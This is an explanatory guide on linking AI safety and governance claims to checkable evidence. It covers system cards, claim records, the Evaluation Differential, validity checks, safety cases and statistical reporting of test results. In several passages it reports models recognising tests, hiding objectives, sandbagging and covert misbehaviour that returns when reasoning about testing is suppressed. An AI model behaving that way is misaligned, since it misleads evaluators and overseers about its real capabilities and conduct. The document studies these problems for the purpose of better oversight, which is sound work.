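# Linking claims to checkable evidence in AI safety and governance documents

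## What it takes for a claim to be checkable

AI developers, governments and expert panels publish documents that describe how safe AI systems are, which rules they meet and what other people should do about them. Developers write the most detailed ones. A system card is a developer's public report on an AI system's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards at release, and a model card covers the same things for a single model. A safety framework sets out how a developer assesses and limits severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also send the European AI Office a risk report, called a Model Report, on each of their most advanced models.

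Governments add official guidance, national AI policies and laws. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) lists 17 such instruments that at least 13 jurisdictions adopted or strengthened between 2019 and early 2026. Expert syntheses gather the research for officials who don't have time to read it all. The main example is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio and colleagues wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

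Most of the regulators, buyers, investors and journalists who use these documents can't repeat the tests in them, and they mostly accept the text as written. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) warned in *Validating Claims About AI* that decisions on regulation and funding already rest on doubtful interpretations of benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The published material often gives even a careful reader little evidence to check. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury could directly verify only 21% of 61 developers' claims from what the developers had released alongside them.

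### The 2020 report on verifiable claims

By 2020 many AI organisations had published ethics principles, but outsiders had almost no way to tell whether anyone followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020), which grew out of an April 2019 workshop in San Francisco, addresses this problem. It began as a paper on trust in AI development generally, but its scope narrowed during drafting to "verifiable claims". These are falsifiable statements, and people can use evidence and arguments to judge how likely they are to be true, without needing certainty. The paper compares this with air travel, where passengers rely on a system of technology, law and inspection and pay little attention to the manufacturer's publicity about safety.

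The co-authors proposed ten mechanisms in three groups:

- **Institutional mechanisms** change what people in AI companies have reason to do and how much others can see of it. They include audits by third parties, red teaming (testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave), rewards for finding bias or safety flaws, and shared records of AI incidents.
- **Software mechanisms** give evidence about a particular system. They include audit trails of how developers built and used it, interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's outputs from its inner workings, and machine learning methods that protect private data.
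- **Hardware mechanisms** concern the computers. They include security features in AI chips, precise measurement of the computing power a project uses, and public money for academics' computing, so that they can test industry's claims themselves.

Auditing has advanced the furthest. Brundage later co-founded AVERI, a research institute for auditing advanced AI, and announced its start in *The Launch of AVERI*. On 3 December 2026, the White House said that six large companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to this under a voluntary accord (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Interpretability is less advanced, and Seth and Sankarapu judge it too immature to verify a model's hidden properties on its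 own.

### Claims, evidence and the link between them

A claim is a statement that can be true or false and that a document's author wants readers to rely on. Evidence is anything that bears on whether the claim is true, such as test results, logs, minutes of a decision or a published study. An evidence link connects the claim to the exact location of the evidence and includes the reason the evidence bears on the claim. A footnote that cites a whole 200-page system card is a poor link, because the reader has to guess which table the author meant and why it matters.

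Definitions of a verifiable claim differ on whether the means of checking it must already exist. The 2020 paper requires only that evidence *could* bear on the statement. CSIRO's *Verifiable Claim for AI System Artifacts* requires a mechanism that substantiates the statement, such as an auditor's certificate. The stricter definition suits a document that people will act on. A claim is therefore checkable when a named kind of reader could reach the evidence and find out whether it supports the claim. Whether a claim is checkable is a separate question from whether it is true.

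A claim is checkable only if it is precise, its source exists, the reader can reach the source, and the source supports the claim. For example, a hypothetical system card might state, "The released model refused 97% of 400 requests for malware (Appendix C)." This claim could fail any of these conditions.

| Condition | How it fails | What would mend it |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is precise | The card has "reliably refuses" in place of the figures, so hardly any result in Appendix C could prove it wrong | Give the rate, the number of requests and the model version |
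| The source exists | The card ends at Appendix B, and nobody ever wrote an Appendix C | Find real evidence or drop the claim |
| The reader can reach it | Appendix C exists, but the developer keeps it in-house | Publish it, or state who may see it |
| The source supports the claim | Appendix C is public, but the test in it used an earlier model | Test the released model, or claim less |

A source that does not exist can't be reached or support a claim, so the second failure always brings the next two with it. It should still be listed separately because the remedy is different. Outsiders can't tell an appendix that nobody wrote from one that the developer is withholding, but a developer that is withholding an appendix can quickly prove it exists by showing it to someone independent.

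A writer who makes every claim precise may end up with sound figures that don't answer the reader's question. The sample promises in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* include one to follow data-use rules that the developer has already specified and one to act in line with society's interests. An auditor could check the first against the logs, but no log would settle the second, which is the one the public cares about. The paper treats this as a general tension, in which narrow properties of a system are easier to verify than broad ones. For example, it is harder to verify that a system is "safe" than to verify any score on a safety test.

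Checking that a cited source exists matters more than it used to, because AI systems sometimes write fluent references to works nobody has published. South Africa's government withdrew a draft national AI policy because it contained such references.

Failures of reach are harder to notice, and often occur in a sentence that mentions a test but gives no further detail. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for dangerous abilities in biology and hacking but did not share the results, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post from the AI Lab Watch blog. A reader can learn from such a sentence only that the company says it ran tests.

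The source must also support the claim, which a quick check of references misses because the source is there and the numbers match. Salaudeen and colleagues use the example of GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. Some developers have cited high scores on it as proof of graduate-level scientific reasoning. The scores do support the claim that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They are weaker support for a claim about specialised science in general, since GPQA leaves out medicine, engineering and open-ended questions. They provide almost no support for a claim about general reasoning, because nobody has shown that the scores carry over to tasks such as logic puzzles or philosophical argument. The model may well reason that broadly, but other evidence is needed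 to show it.

This condition is hardest to meet for claims that something is absent. A test can show that a model has an ability, since the model only has to display it. Showing that a model has no hidden objective is harder because, as Seth and Sankarapu point out, a model that hides the objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. This is a practical concern, since Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. Seth and Sankarapu call a claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproduce the check, or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the conclusion. They add that a fragile claim may be both true and useful, but they object to readers giving it more weight than its evidence supports.

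### What checking means for different statements

Suppose the invented system card continued, "The model therefore meets our misuse standard, criminals will gain little from it, and other developers should adopt our filter." Together, the two sentences contain a factual claim, a compliance claim, a forecast and a recommendation, and each needs a different kind of check.

A reader checks the **factual claim** about the 97% by comparing it with the evidence. What the evidence must include depends on the claim. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists the requirements for several types. To check a refusal rate, a reader needs the set of prompts, the method for judging answers, the scoring rules and the exact model version. To check that outside testers found no significant help towards chemical, biological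 or nuclear weapons, a reader needs the test protocol and its scope, the threshold for "significant", and the reasons for that threshold. According to the paper, developers almost never publish the protocol or those reasons.

A **compliance claim** is a claim that an organisation or system meets a stated rule, standard or commitment. Checking it requires looking at both the facts and the rule's wording. If the misuse standard requires refusal of at least 95% of requests for malware, the 97% refusal rate meets it. If the standard requires "adequate safeguards", the claim may remain open even when the facts are undisputed. Laws have the same problem. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee certain AI systems be able to interpret the output correctly, but it sets no measure of "correctly". Seth and Sankarapu observe that a developer could meet a lenient reading with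 heat maps of which inputs the model weighed most, though such maps are not good evidence that anyone has understood the model. They therefore treat whether evidence is legally sufficient as a separate question from whether an outsider can verify the underlying property.

Phrases such as "safe enough for release" are only partly factual. Vishwarupe and colleagues call them normative, in contrast to descriptive claims, which only report a score. They propose a rule of thumb that a claim is normative if the paper's abstract, conclusion or policy section uses it to argue for a release decision, or to argue that a safeguard is adequate or that a model is above or below a danger threshold. A checker should first ask what standard "enough" refers to. If there is a written standard, the phrase becomes a compliance claim. Otherwise, it contains a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and the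 author should say whose judgement that is.

A reader can't check a **forecast** against the outcome until the time comes, but can check today whether it names an event, a date and a probability, and on what basis the forecaster chose them. "Criminals will gain little" includes none of these details. Expert documents are often vague too, sometimes for honest reasons. Bengio and colleagues wrote that progress in AI up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. That is a fair statement of uncertainty, but almost no outcome could contradict it. They also drew on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for more specific scenarios. A dated probability is easier to check, though a single outcome is little evidence of its accuracy. An event given a 30% probability will happen fairly often, so a reader needs a run of forecasts to judge whether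 to trust the forecaster's percentages.

A **recommendation** says what someone should do, so it is not true or false in the way the other claims are. It rests on factual claims, which a reader can check, and on a value judgement, which the author can only state openly. For example, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that governments pay for much more academic computing power so that researchers can verify industry's claims. A reader can check whether researchers lack computing power and whether that is what prevents them from verifying the claims. Whether independent verification is worth the money is for governments and voters to decide. The International AI Safety Report deliberately makes no specific policy recommendations, so a ministry that cites it in support of a particular law has supplied the value judgement itself.

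### Checkable by whom

Whether a reader can check a claim depends on what they can access. A member of the public has the published text and the released product. A regulator may hold documents that the public never sees, as the European AI Office does with Model Reports. An assessor under a confidentiality agreement may see internal records, question staff and test unreleased versions of the model.

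METR (2025), a research organisation that assesses AI risks, described having such access when it reviewed the developer Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. Anthropic gave it existing internal documents, including an unredacted copy of the report and a draft of the company's internal review, as well as written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. For a later review of a different Anthropic risk report, METR had a version that included five passages left out of the public one, and answers to more than two dozen questions (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR 2026). METR tries to mark the conclusions that depend on non-public evidence, which shows ordinary readers where they cannot check Anthropic's claims and have to decide how far to trust METR.

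How much trust is reasonable depends on how deeply the assessor looked. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system, with limited internal information, and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they spend months, read internal safety documents, interview staff across the company and repeat a sample of the company's tests. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered the top two levels not yet feasible. They noted that assessors depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, so readers have reason to check who paid for an assessment.

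Some checks are possible only with enough access to the model. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which simple classifiers, applied to a model's internal activity, detected 95–99% of its deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. That check requires access to the model's internals, which independent assessors do not routinely get. Seth and Sankarapu also compared seven laws, guidelines and international agreements with the access that outside assessors ordinarily have, and found none whose demands the assessors could verify in full.

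Developers have good reasons for keeping some evidence back. A full set of biological-weapons test questions with answers could itself help an attacker, and Vishwarupe and colleagues do not want it published. They sort claims into three tiers according to who can see the evidence. If the evidence is public, the claim can carry full weight. If only a confidential panel or approved auditors can see it, the claim can carry strong but qualified weight, and the developer publishes a summary with reasons for each redaction. If nobody outside may see it, the developer may still mention the claim as context, but may not use it to support a conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. A developer could fairly reply that this weakens true claims about the most dangerous abilities, where openness is most hazardous. It does, and that is a reason to build secure ways for assessors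 to see the evidence, but until those exist, readers cannot tell the true claims in that tier from the false ones.

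## Splitting a document into claims and arguments

A reader can check only one claim at a time, but most AI documents mix claims with background, promises and descriptions of methods. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 has about 60 pages, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 has more than 200. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, by Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, two annotators searched the GPT-5 card for claims and settled doubtful cases with a third expert. Their meetings alone took about ten hours over three weeks, and the team ended up with 74 claims.

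### From a sentence to a claim and its evidence

The work has four steps:

1. **Extract each claim.** Copy the sentence word for word, then divide it until each part could be true while the others are false. "Our tested safeguards keep criminals from misusing the model" contains three claims: the developer tested the safeguards, criminals don't misuse the model, and the safeguards are the reason.
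2. **Fix its scope.** Write down the system version, the setting in which people use it, the threshold that counts as success, and the date. Where the document omits one of these, write "not stated" and don't guess.
3. **Name the evidence.** Decide which result would support the claim and which would refute it, and do so before looking at what the author cites. A reader who starts from the citation easily settles for evidence that is merely on the same subject.
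4. **State the inference.** Complete the sentence "This evidence supports the claim because...".

The fourth step reveals the most problems. The invented system card, for example, reports a 97% refusal rate on 400 requests for malware and concludes that criminals will gain little from the model. This conclusion follows only if the 400 requests resemble what criminals ask for, the 3% of requests that succeeded do little harm, and the model behaves in ordinary use as it did in the test. Each of these is a further claim that needs its own evidence, and the card contains none of them.

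### The claim record

Someone who checks dozens of claims needs them in a fixed form. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a claim specification record, designed for claims about behaviour that may change when a model recognises a test. The paper cites work in which Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition on about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

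The record has eight fields, which the table fills in for an invented claim.

| Field | What goes in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim | The exact words | "The released model reliably refuses requests for malware" |
| Property | The behaviour in question | Refusing to write working malware |
| Scoring function | The rule that turns each answer into a number | 1 for a refusal, 0 for usable code |
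| Safety direction | Whether a higher score is safer or riskier | Higher is safer |
| Logical form | Existence, bound, prevalence or threshold | Threshold: at least 95% |
| Deployment context | Where people will use the model | Public chat service, text only |
| Evidence source | Where the evidence stands | Appendix C, 400 requests |
| Model version | The exact version tested | Version released on 1 June 2026 |

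Useful additions for general use are the date of the test, the inference from step four, and the kind of reader who can access the evidence. Some fields will stay empty for other kinds of claims, such as the scoring function for "The board approved the release".

The logical form matters because it determines how much of a claim survives if the model behaves differently in tests. Let *P_T* be the average score in test-like settings and *P_D* the average in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference the Evaluation Differential:

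*ED = P_T − P_D*

An existence claim ("the model can do this") holds whatever the value of *ED*, since the model did the thing at least under test conditions. A prevalence claim ("the model does this 5% of the time") becomes weaker as the gap between test results and ordinary use grows. A threshold claim can be false even when the test result appears to satisfy it. In the paper's hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs, and the developer claims that the rate in ordinary use is at most 10%. If other evidence puts *ED* at −20 percentage points, the rate in ordinary use is 5 − (−20) = 25%.

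An overall average cannot show whether a model scores differently in tests and in ordinary use. If one model scores 1 in every test and 0 in ordinary use, and another scores 0.5 in both, each averages 0.5 over an even mixture of the two settings. An auditor therefore has to measure the settings separately. Where that is impossible, the paper classes the claim as undetermined.

This kind of audit ends with a restricted claim report, which lists the original claim, the narrower claim that the evidence supports, and the reason for the change. One of the paper's cases is training that OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research used to reduce covert misbehaviour. The misbehaviour fell, but it rose again when experimenters suppressed the model's reasoning about being tested. The restricted claim is therefore that the training reduced covert actions under the reported test conditions.

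Vishwarupe and colleagues also propose a claim registry. Each claim in a system card would get an identifier, linked to its property, scoring rule, evidence and current status. When a new audit or model version changed the status, the developer could update that entry without rewriting the card, and readers could see which claims nobody had audited. The safety institutes of several countries could eventually share one registry. They acknowledge that the proposal is weak if the developer alone decides what counts as ordinary use, because it can then choose conditions that make the model look better. Independent auditors would need a say in that choice.

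### Does the evidence support the claim?

A completed record shows the claim and the evidence side by side. In their guide for policymakers, Salaudeen and colleagues ask three questions about the pair: what exactly is someone claiming, what did they test, and does the test support the claim?

The answer to the first question depends partly on whether the claim concerns a *criterion*, which people can measure directly, or a *construct*, which they can't. Arithmetic accuracy is a criterion, and high scores on standardised maths tests are good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator. Intelligence is a construct, so high scores on Olympiad problems don't establish it without a further argument about what intelligence is and why those problems measure it.

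Behind the third question are five types of validity, a term for how far evidence and theory support a particular reading of test scores. Applied to the invented malware test, they give five different checks:

- **Content validity:** does the test cover all the relevant cases? The 400 requests might include ransomware but no spyware.
- **Criterion validity:** do the scores agree with an established measure? Security experts who grade the same answers might reach a different refusal rate.
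- **Construct validity:** does the test measure the intended quality? The model might be reacting to the word "malware" and comply when a user describes the same program in other terms.
- **External validity:** do the results carry over to other settings? All the requests might be in English, or come from a chat window when many customers use the model as an agent with tools.
- **Consequential validity:** what happens when people act on the scores? A developer that trains for a higher refusal rate might also block the security staff who defend against malware.

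A test can pass some of these checks and fail others, and the outcome depends on the claim, as it did with GPQA. Calling a benchmark valid is therefore incomplete unless you name the claim it supports. Readers can use the checks to look for weaknesses, but two careful readers may still disagree about how serious a weakness is. Salaudeen and colleagues describe their own ratings of GPQA as subjective. The guide recommends that developers state which claims their tests are meant to support, and why, before deploying AI in critical areas such as healthcare.

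### Safety cases

Some claims, such as "This model poses no unacceptable cyber risk", are too broad for any single test. Engineers in other industries handle such claims with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 and that it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

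*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists four necessary parts of a safety case: an argument, evidence, an objective and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome, namely that the system is safe enough. "The design follows the standard" and "we used the best available tests" don't qualify, because they describe a product and a process, and a system could meet both descriptions and still be dangerous.

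Developers can use a safety case to decide whether a model meets their own safety framework. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) describes a process in which a writer drafts the case and a red team looks for faults. The red team then either returns the case to the writer or passes it to a decision-maker, who can also send it back.

Writers usually draw the argument as a tree, with the broadest claim at the top and evidence at the bottom. The two common notations are Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN).

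| Role in the argument | CAE | GSN |
|---|---|---|
| A statement the writer wants to establish | Claim | Goal |
| The reasoning that links it to what lies below | Argument | Strategy |
| A test result, record or other support | Evidence | Solution |
| A premise that the reasoning relies on | Side-claim | Assumption |
| The system, setting and definitions | Part of the claim's wording | Context |
| The reason for choosing a goal or strategy | Part of the argument's wording | Justification |

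GSN has six kinds of element and two kinds of connecting line, one for support and one for context. CAE has fewer symbols and is easier for newcomers to read, but GSN makes it harder to leave out the context. Both have ways to mark a weak point, such as a *defeater*, which is a reason the evidence might not support a claim.

There are two main ways to break a top claim into sub-claims. **Decomposition** divides a claim into parts. For example, the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk can be divided into claims that it poses none through phishing, none through malware, and so on. This needs a side-claim that the list is complete. **Substitution** replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something similar. For example, the claim that a model is poor at finding software flaws can be replaced with the claim that it fails a set of flaw-finding exercises. This needs a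 side-claim that the exercises resemble real work. A checker should read the side-claims early, because a missing part or an unrepresentative test can make the top claim false even when every sub-claim looks sound.

### The cyber inability template

The most detailed public example is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and the UK AI Safety Institute, now called the AI Security Institute. It uses CAE to show how a developer could argue that a model is too weak at hacking to cause unacceptable risk. This is an *inability* argument, meaning that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. The paper uses this kind of argument because it is the simplest and because developers mostly relied on it at the time. Once a model acquires the ability, the argument fails, and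 the developer has to argue instead that safeguards contain the model (*control*) or that it behaves well despite its abilities (*trustworthiness*).

The top objective is that the system as a whole poses no unacceptable risk. The template only sketches this objective and its division into cyber risk, weapons risk, loss of control and other domains. The detailed argument starts with the claim about cyber risk and ends with individual test results.

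The claim about cyber risk divides into conventional attacks, which experts understand, and novel attacks. Developers can't test for attacks nobody has seen yet, so for these the template relies on monitoring after release, a protocol for revising the safety case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. Conventional attacks divide further into risk models, each combining an attacker, a method and a target. The template works through one branch, in which the attacker is a technical non-expert, such as a data analyst with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The claim is that the model cannot raise this person to the level of a security professional with one to three years' experience at finding or exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. Developers should at least test the easiest harmful attacks, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely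 to help with harder ones. This assumes that models gain abilities in order of difficulty, which might not hold for a model with uneven abilities.

Testing a model's attacks on a real power station would be dangerous, so the developer uses proxy tasks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, where the solver must find a hidden string in a target system. One set tests finding flaws and the other tests exploiting them. The developer then has to show that the exercises predict real-world skill and that the pass marks separate one level of attacker from the next. The best way to set the marks is to measure how non-experts and junior professionals perform with only an internet search. According to the template, commercial pressure may tempt evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on.

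**From exercises to results.** The model can attempt the exercises alone, with an evaluator's help or as an assistant to human volunteers. The safety case needs results from each setup that matters for the risk model. It also needs evidence that the testers drew out the model's full ability. They can miss some of it if they use poor prompts and tools, or if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered sandbagging very unlikely in the models of the time. By May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues listed it among the behaviours for which a reassuring test result is most likely to mislead, so a writer who uses the template now needs much stronger evidence that the model is not sandbagging.

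Several side-claims in the template have no supporting evidence. The claim that conventional and novel attacks together cover all attacks doesn't need any, because it is true by definition. But the template also claims that poor testing and sandbagging are the only important reasons for underestimating a model, which could be false.

The template also treats each claim as either true or false, which hides how doubts accumulate. If a top claim needs ten sub-claims to hold, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60% (0.95¹⁰). Goemans and colleagues suggest attaching probabilities to claims for this reason. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem by applying Assurance 2.0 to the same template. Assurance 2.0 is a method for building a safety case and judging how much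 confidence it deserves.

### Types of claim and argument

The cyber template covers one risk and one kind of argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted the findings to identify parts that writers could reuse elsewhere.

A writer can make three main types of claim about a system's safety. The first is that the system is safe, either outright or compared with something else. The second is that it is safe within stated limits, such as text-only use by authorised staff. The third rests on what the system cannot do, perhaps because it has no internet access. The evidence falls into seven categories: tests and user studies, comparisons, risk models, expert judgement, formal proofs, records from real use, and studies of a model's internal workings.

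The types of argument are the most useful part for a checker, because each has a premise that tends to go unexamined:

| Type of argument | How it runs | Premise to check |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrative | Several layers of protection each work, so the system is safe | The layers don't all fail for the same reason |
| Comparative | The system is no worse than an accepted one | The accepted one is itself safe enough |
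| Risk-based | The estimated risk is below a limit | The estimate is sound and the limit is acceptable |
| Causal | The developer found the cause of a failure and removed it | It was the real cause, and the only one |
| Capability-oriented | The system is unable to do the harm | Nobody can restore the ability |
| Normative | The system follows a recognised framework | Systems that follow the framework are safe |

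The categories overlap on purpose, and a full case will combine several. Lee and colleagues also provide four ready-made patterns, one each for abilities that developers discover only during testing, comparisons with no correct answer, systems that keep changing, and decisions based on numerical limits.

The review found three recurring weaknesses in existing work. Comparative claims often lack a defined threshold or an account of how safe the comparator is. Many safety cases don't state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is. At most a tenth of the studies connect claims to monitoring after release.

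The paper's case study shows how easily a claim can go beyond its evidence. In a government pilot, an AI model replaced one of the two people who score each tender. No correct scores exist, so the researchers compared the new arrangement with the old one on 200 synthetic tenders. Inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% without it. The top claim is that the new process is at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one, but these figures measure only agreement between reviewers. Two reviewers with the same bias against small suppliers could still agree almost perfectly. The researchers also measured fairness, and the fairness part of the claim depends on those results.

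### Working back from a published document

The writer of a safety case starts from a top claim and looks for evidence. Readers of a system card, by contrast, have claims and test results but no statement of what these were supposed to establish. Khuu and colleagues extracted the 74 claims from the GPT-5 card, then worked out which requirement each claim seemed to answer. This produced 22 requirements, none of which OpenAI had written down in that form.

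They then drew *justification diagrams*, which link a requirement (the conclusion) to the developer's strategy for meeting it and the evidence that supports the strategy. For the requirement "GPT-5 shall be fair", the strategy is to measure the model's biases, and the only evidence is a result on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about social bias. The card doesn't define fairness or specify which groups it applies to.

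The claims were very unevenly distributed. Of the 74, 29 concerned the requirement that the system have little or no chemical or biological weapons capability, while fairness and support for multiple languages had one each. The card covers chemical and biological risk under one heading, but diagramming the weapons requirement showed that the argument about chemical capability rests on a single threshold assessment plus the safeguards, whereas the biological argument has three additional strategies. Half the evidence for the whole requirement concerns safeguards, so a general failure of the safeguards would undermine both arguments.

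These counts show where OpenAI wrote most, but they don't measure the strength of its evidence, because one good experiment can outweigh ten weak ones. Every box in the fairness diagram is filled because BBQ results exist, but a reader has to judge the validity of those results to see how little they establish. The researchers also reconstructed the requirements themselves, and they note that they would need to interview the people who wrote the card to confirm the reconstruction. Still, the method is a practical way for a reader outside the company to discover that a 60-page document has almost nothing on a subject.

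### Objections to AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering and law at the University of York, argue that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but leave out much of the method. Their main complaint is that AI safety cases start too late. In aviation or nuclear power, a safety case covers the system from early design to retirement. In AI, safety cases mostly address whether to release a model, using tests of the finished model. They point out that aircraft are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that a test flight without a crash would not be enough on its own to show safety. For AI, such decisions would include filtering weapons-related material out of the training data.

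They also fault the cyber template for resting its claim about novel attacks directly on evidence, with no argument in between. The missing argument matters because monitoring and an emergency plan are evidence that a developer would respond to a new kind of attack, but they don't show that the response would come before serious harm. The template itself lists a response that comes too late as a defeater.

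A broader worry is "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already believed. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases, because the format harms reasoning. Feakins and colleagues reply that preparing a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development, so the problem is how AI researchers have used the format.

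Earlier and parallel work answers part of the York criticism. Goemans and colleagues said in 2024 that assurance before deployment also mattered, and that a case covering all risks over a system's whole life was not yet feasible. Lee and colleagues argue that AI differs from aircraft because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Design records are therefore weaker evidence than they are in aviation, and safety cases have to rely more on tests. This is a good reason to keep testing central, but not to leave out design decisions that a developer can document. Buhl and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for an advanced AI system. Until that changes, a safety case is best read as an account of what its author is relying on.

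### A recommendation taken apart

The same steps work on advice, with one addition for the value judgement. Suppose a policy report contains this sentence: "AI models now help amateurs find security flaws, so the government should make developers verify the identity of everyone who uses a model with strong hacking skills." The conclusion needs at least four separate statements, although the sentence reads as one fact and one conclusion.

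| Part | Precise version | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual premise | With model M, version 2, non-experts are at least twice as likely to find a serious flaw within a week | A randomised trial against a group with only web search | Both groups do equally well |
| Factual premise | Most amateur attackers who use AI get it from developers that don't verify identity | Investigators' records of past attacks | Most used stolen accounts or models they had downloaded |
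| Causal premise | Mandatory checks would cut successful amateur attacks by at least a fifth within a year | A larger fall in attacks through developers that introduced checks, with no matching rise elsewhere | Attackers move to other models and the total stays the same |
| Value judgement | A cut of that size justifies the loss of privacy and the delays for honest researchers | No test settles this; the author states who bears the costs and whose judgement it is | Reasons to weigh the costs differently |

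The original sentence mentions only the first premise. A footnote to an excellent trial would make the whole recommendation look well supported, even though the trial would not cover where attackers get their models or what they would do if one supplier turned them away. The causal premise can also be false when the second premise is true, because people who now use an unverified service could later switch to a downloaded model.

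Even if all three empirical premises are established, a reader who puts more weight on privacy could reject the recommendation without making a factual mistake. So could a reader who believes that a cheaper measure, such as monitoring accounts for signs of attack, would achieve the same reduction. The second objection is factual, and it challenges the unstated premise that identity checks are better than the alternatives. That premise needs its own row in the table, with its own evidence.

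## Reporting test results so that outsiders can check them

A test score means little without an account of how the testers got it. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new model o3 and the older o1 had both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to find faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI had used a version with one correct option per question. The test's designer, SecureBio, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to pick every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier version. OpenAI's report named the format, but few readers would have guessed that this format could hide an improvement.

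### What to report about a test

A reader needs nine kinds of detail to check a claim that rests on a test.

| Detail | What to report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, and how it differs from the released one | The testers used an earlier, weaker version |
| Safeguards | Which were on, and whether testers tried to get round them | A refusal looks like a lack of ability |
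| Tasks | Their number and format, a sample question, and any change to the standard test | An easy format hides a difference between models |
| Prompts and tools | The instructions, tools and limits on time or length | A low score reflects poor prompting |
| Scoring | Who or what graded the answers, by which rules, and how far graders agreed | An AI grader favours answers from related models |
| Attempts | The number of runs, and whether the score is an average or the best | A best-of-five score passes for a typical one |
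| Human baseline | How many people took the test, their qualifications and their scores | Nobody can tell whether 40% is good |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | A chance difference looks real |
| Tester and access | Who ran the test, who paid, and what they could see | Readers overrate the tester's independence |

Most of these rows come from *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025). The row on testers and their access draws on *Audit Cards*, by Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025).

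Developers should ideally test a model both with and without its safeguards. Results with safeguards are closer to what an ordinary user would get, and results without them are closer to what an attacker could get by bypassing them. The unprotected model can score lower. McCaslin and colleagues point out that OpenAI's o1 did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards than without them, possibly because the training that removed the refusals also made the model less capable.

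As the Canadian AI Safety Institute says in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the report should also state the purpose of the test and the kind of user it represents. Even a well-documented test of typical use is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do.

### What 50 clean attempts show

Small tests with perfect results are easy to overstate. Suppose testers make 50 attempts to get a harmful answer from a model, and all of them fail. The observed rate is zero, but a model that occasionally gives harmful answers could also get through 50 attempts by luck. If the true rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of no harmful answers is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

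*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058*

If 50 tests produce no failures, the testers can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 6%. If the rate were higher, 50 tests without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

| Published wording | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "We got no harmful answers in 50 attempts with the prompts in Appendix C" | Yes | It reports only what happened |
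| "For attempts like these, the rate is below about 6% (95% confidence)" | Yes | The calculation gives this bound, if the attempts were independent and the grading was sound |
| "The model gives harmful answers less than 1% of the time" | No | A model with a rate of exactly 1% would pass this test about 60% of the time |
| "The model does not give harmful answers" | No | No finite number of clean attempts can establish a rate of zero |
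| "It is safer than our last model, which gave one harmful answer in 50" | No | With a true rate of 2%, zero and one are about equally likely |
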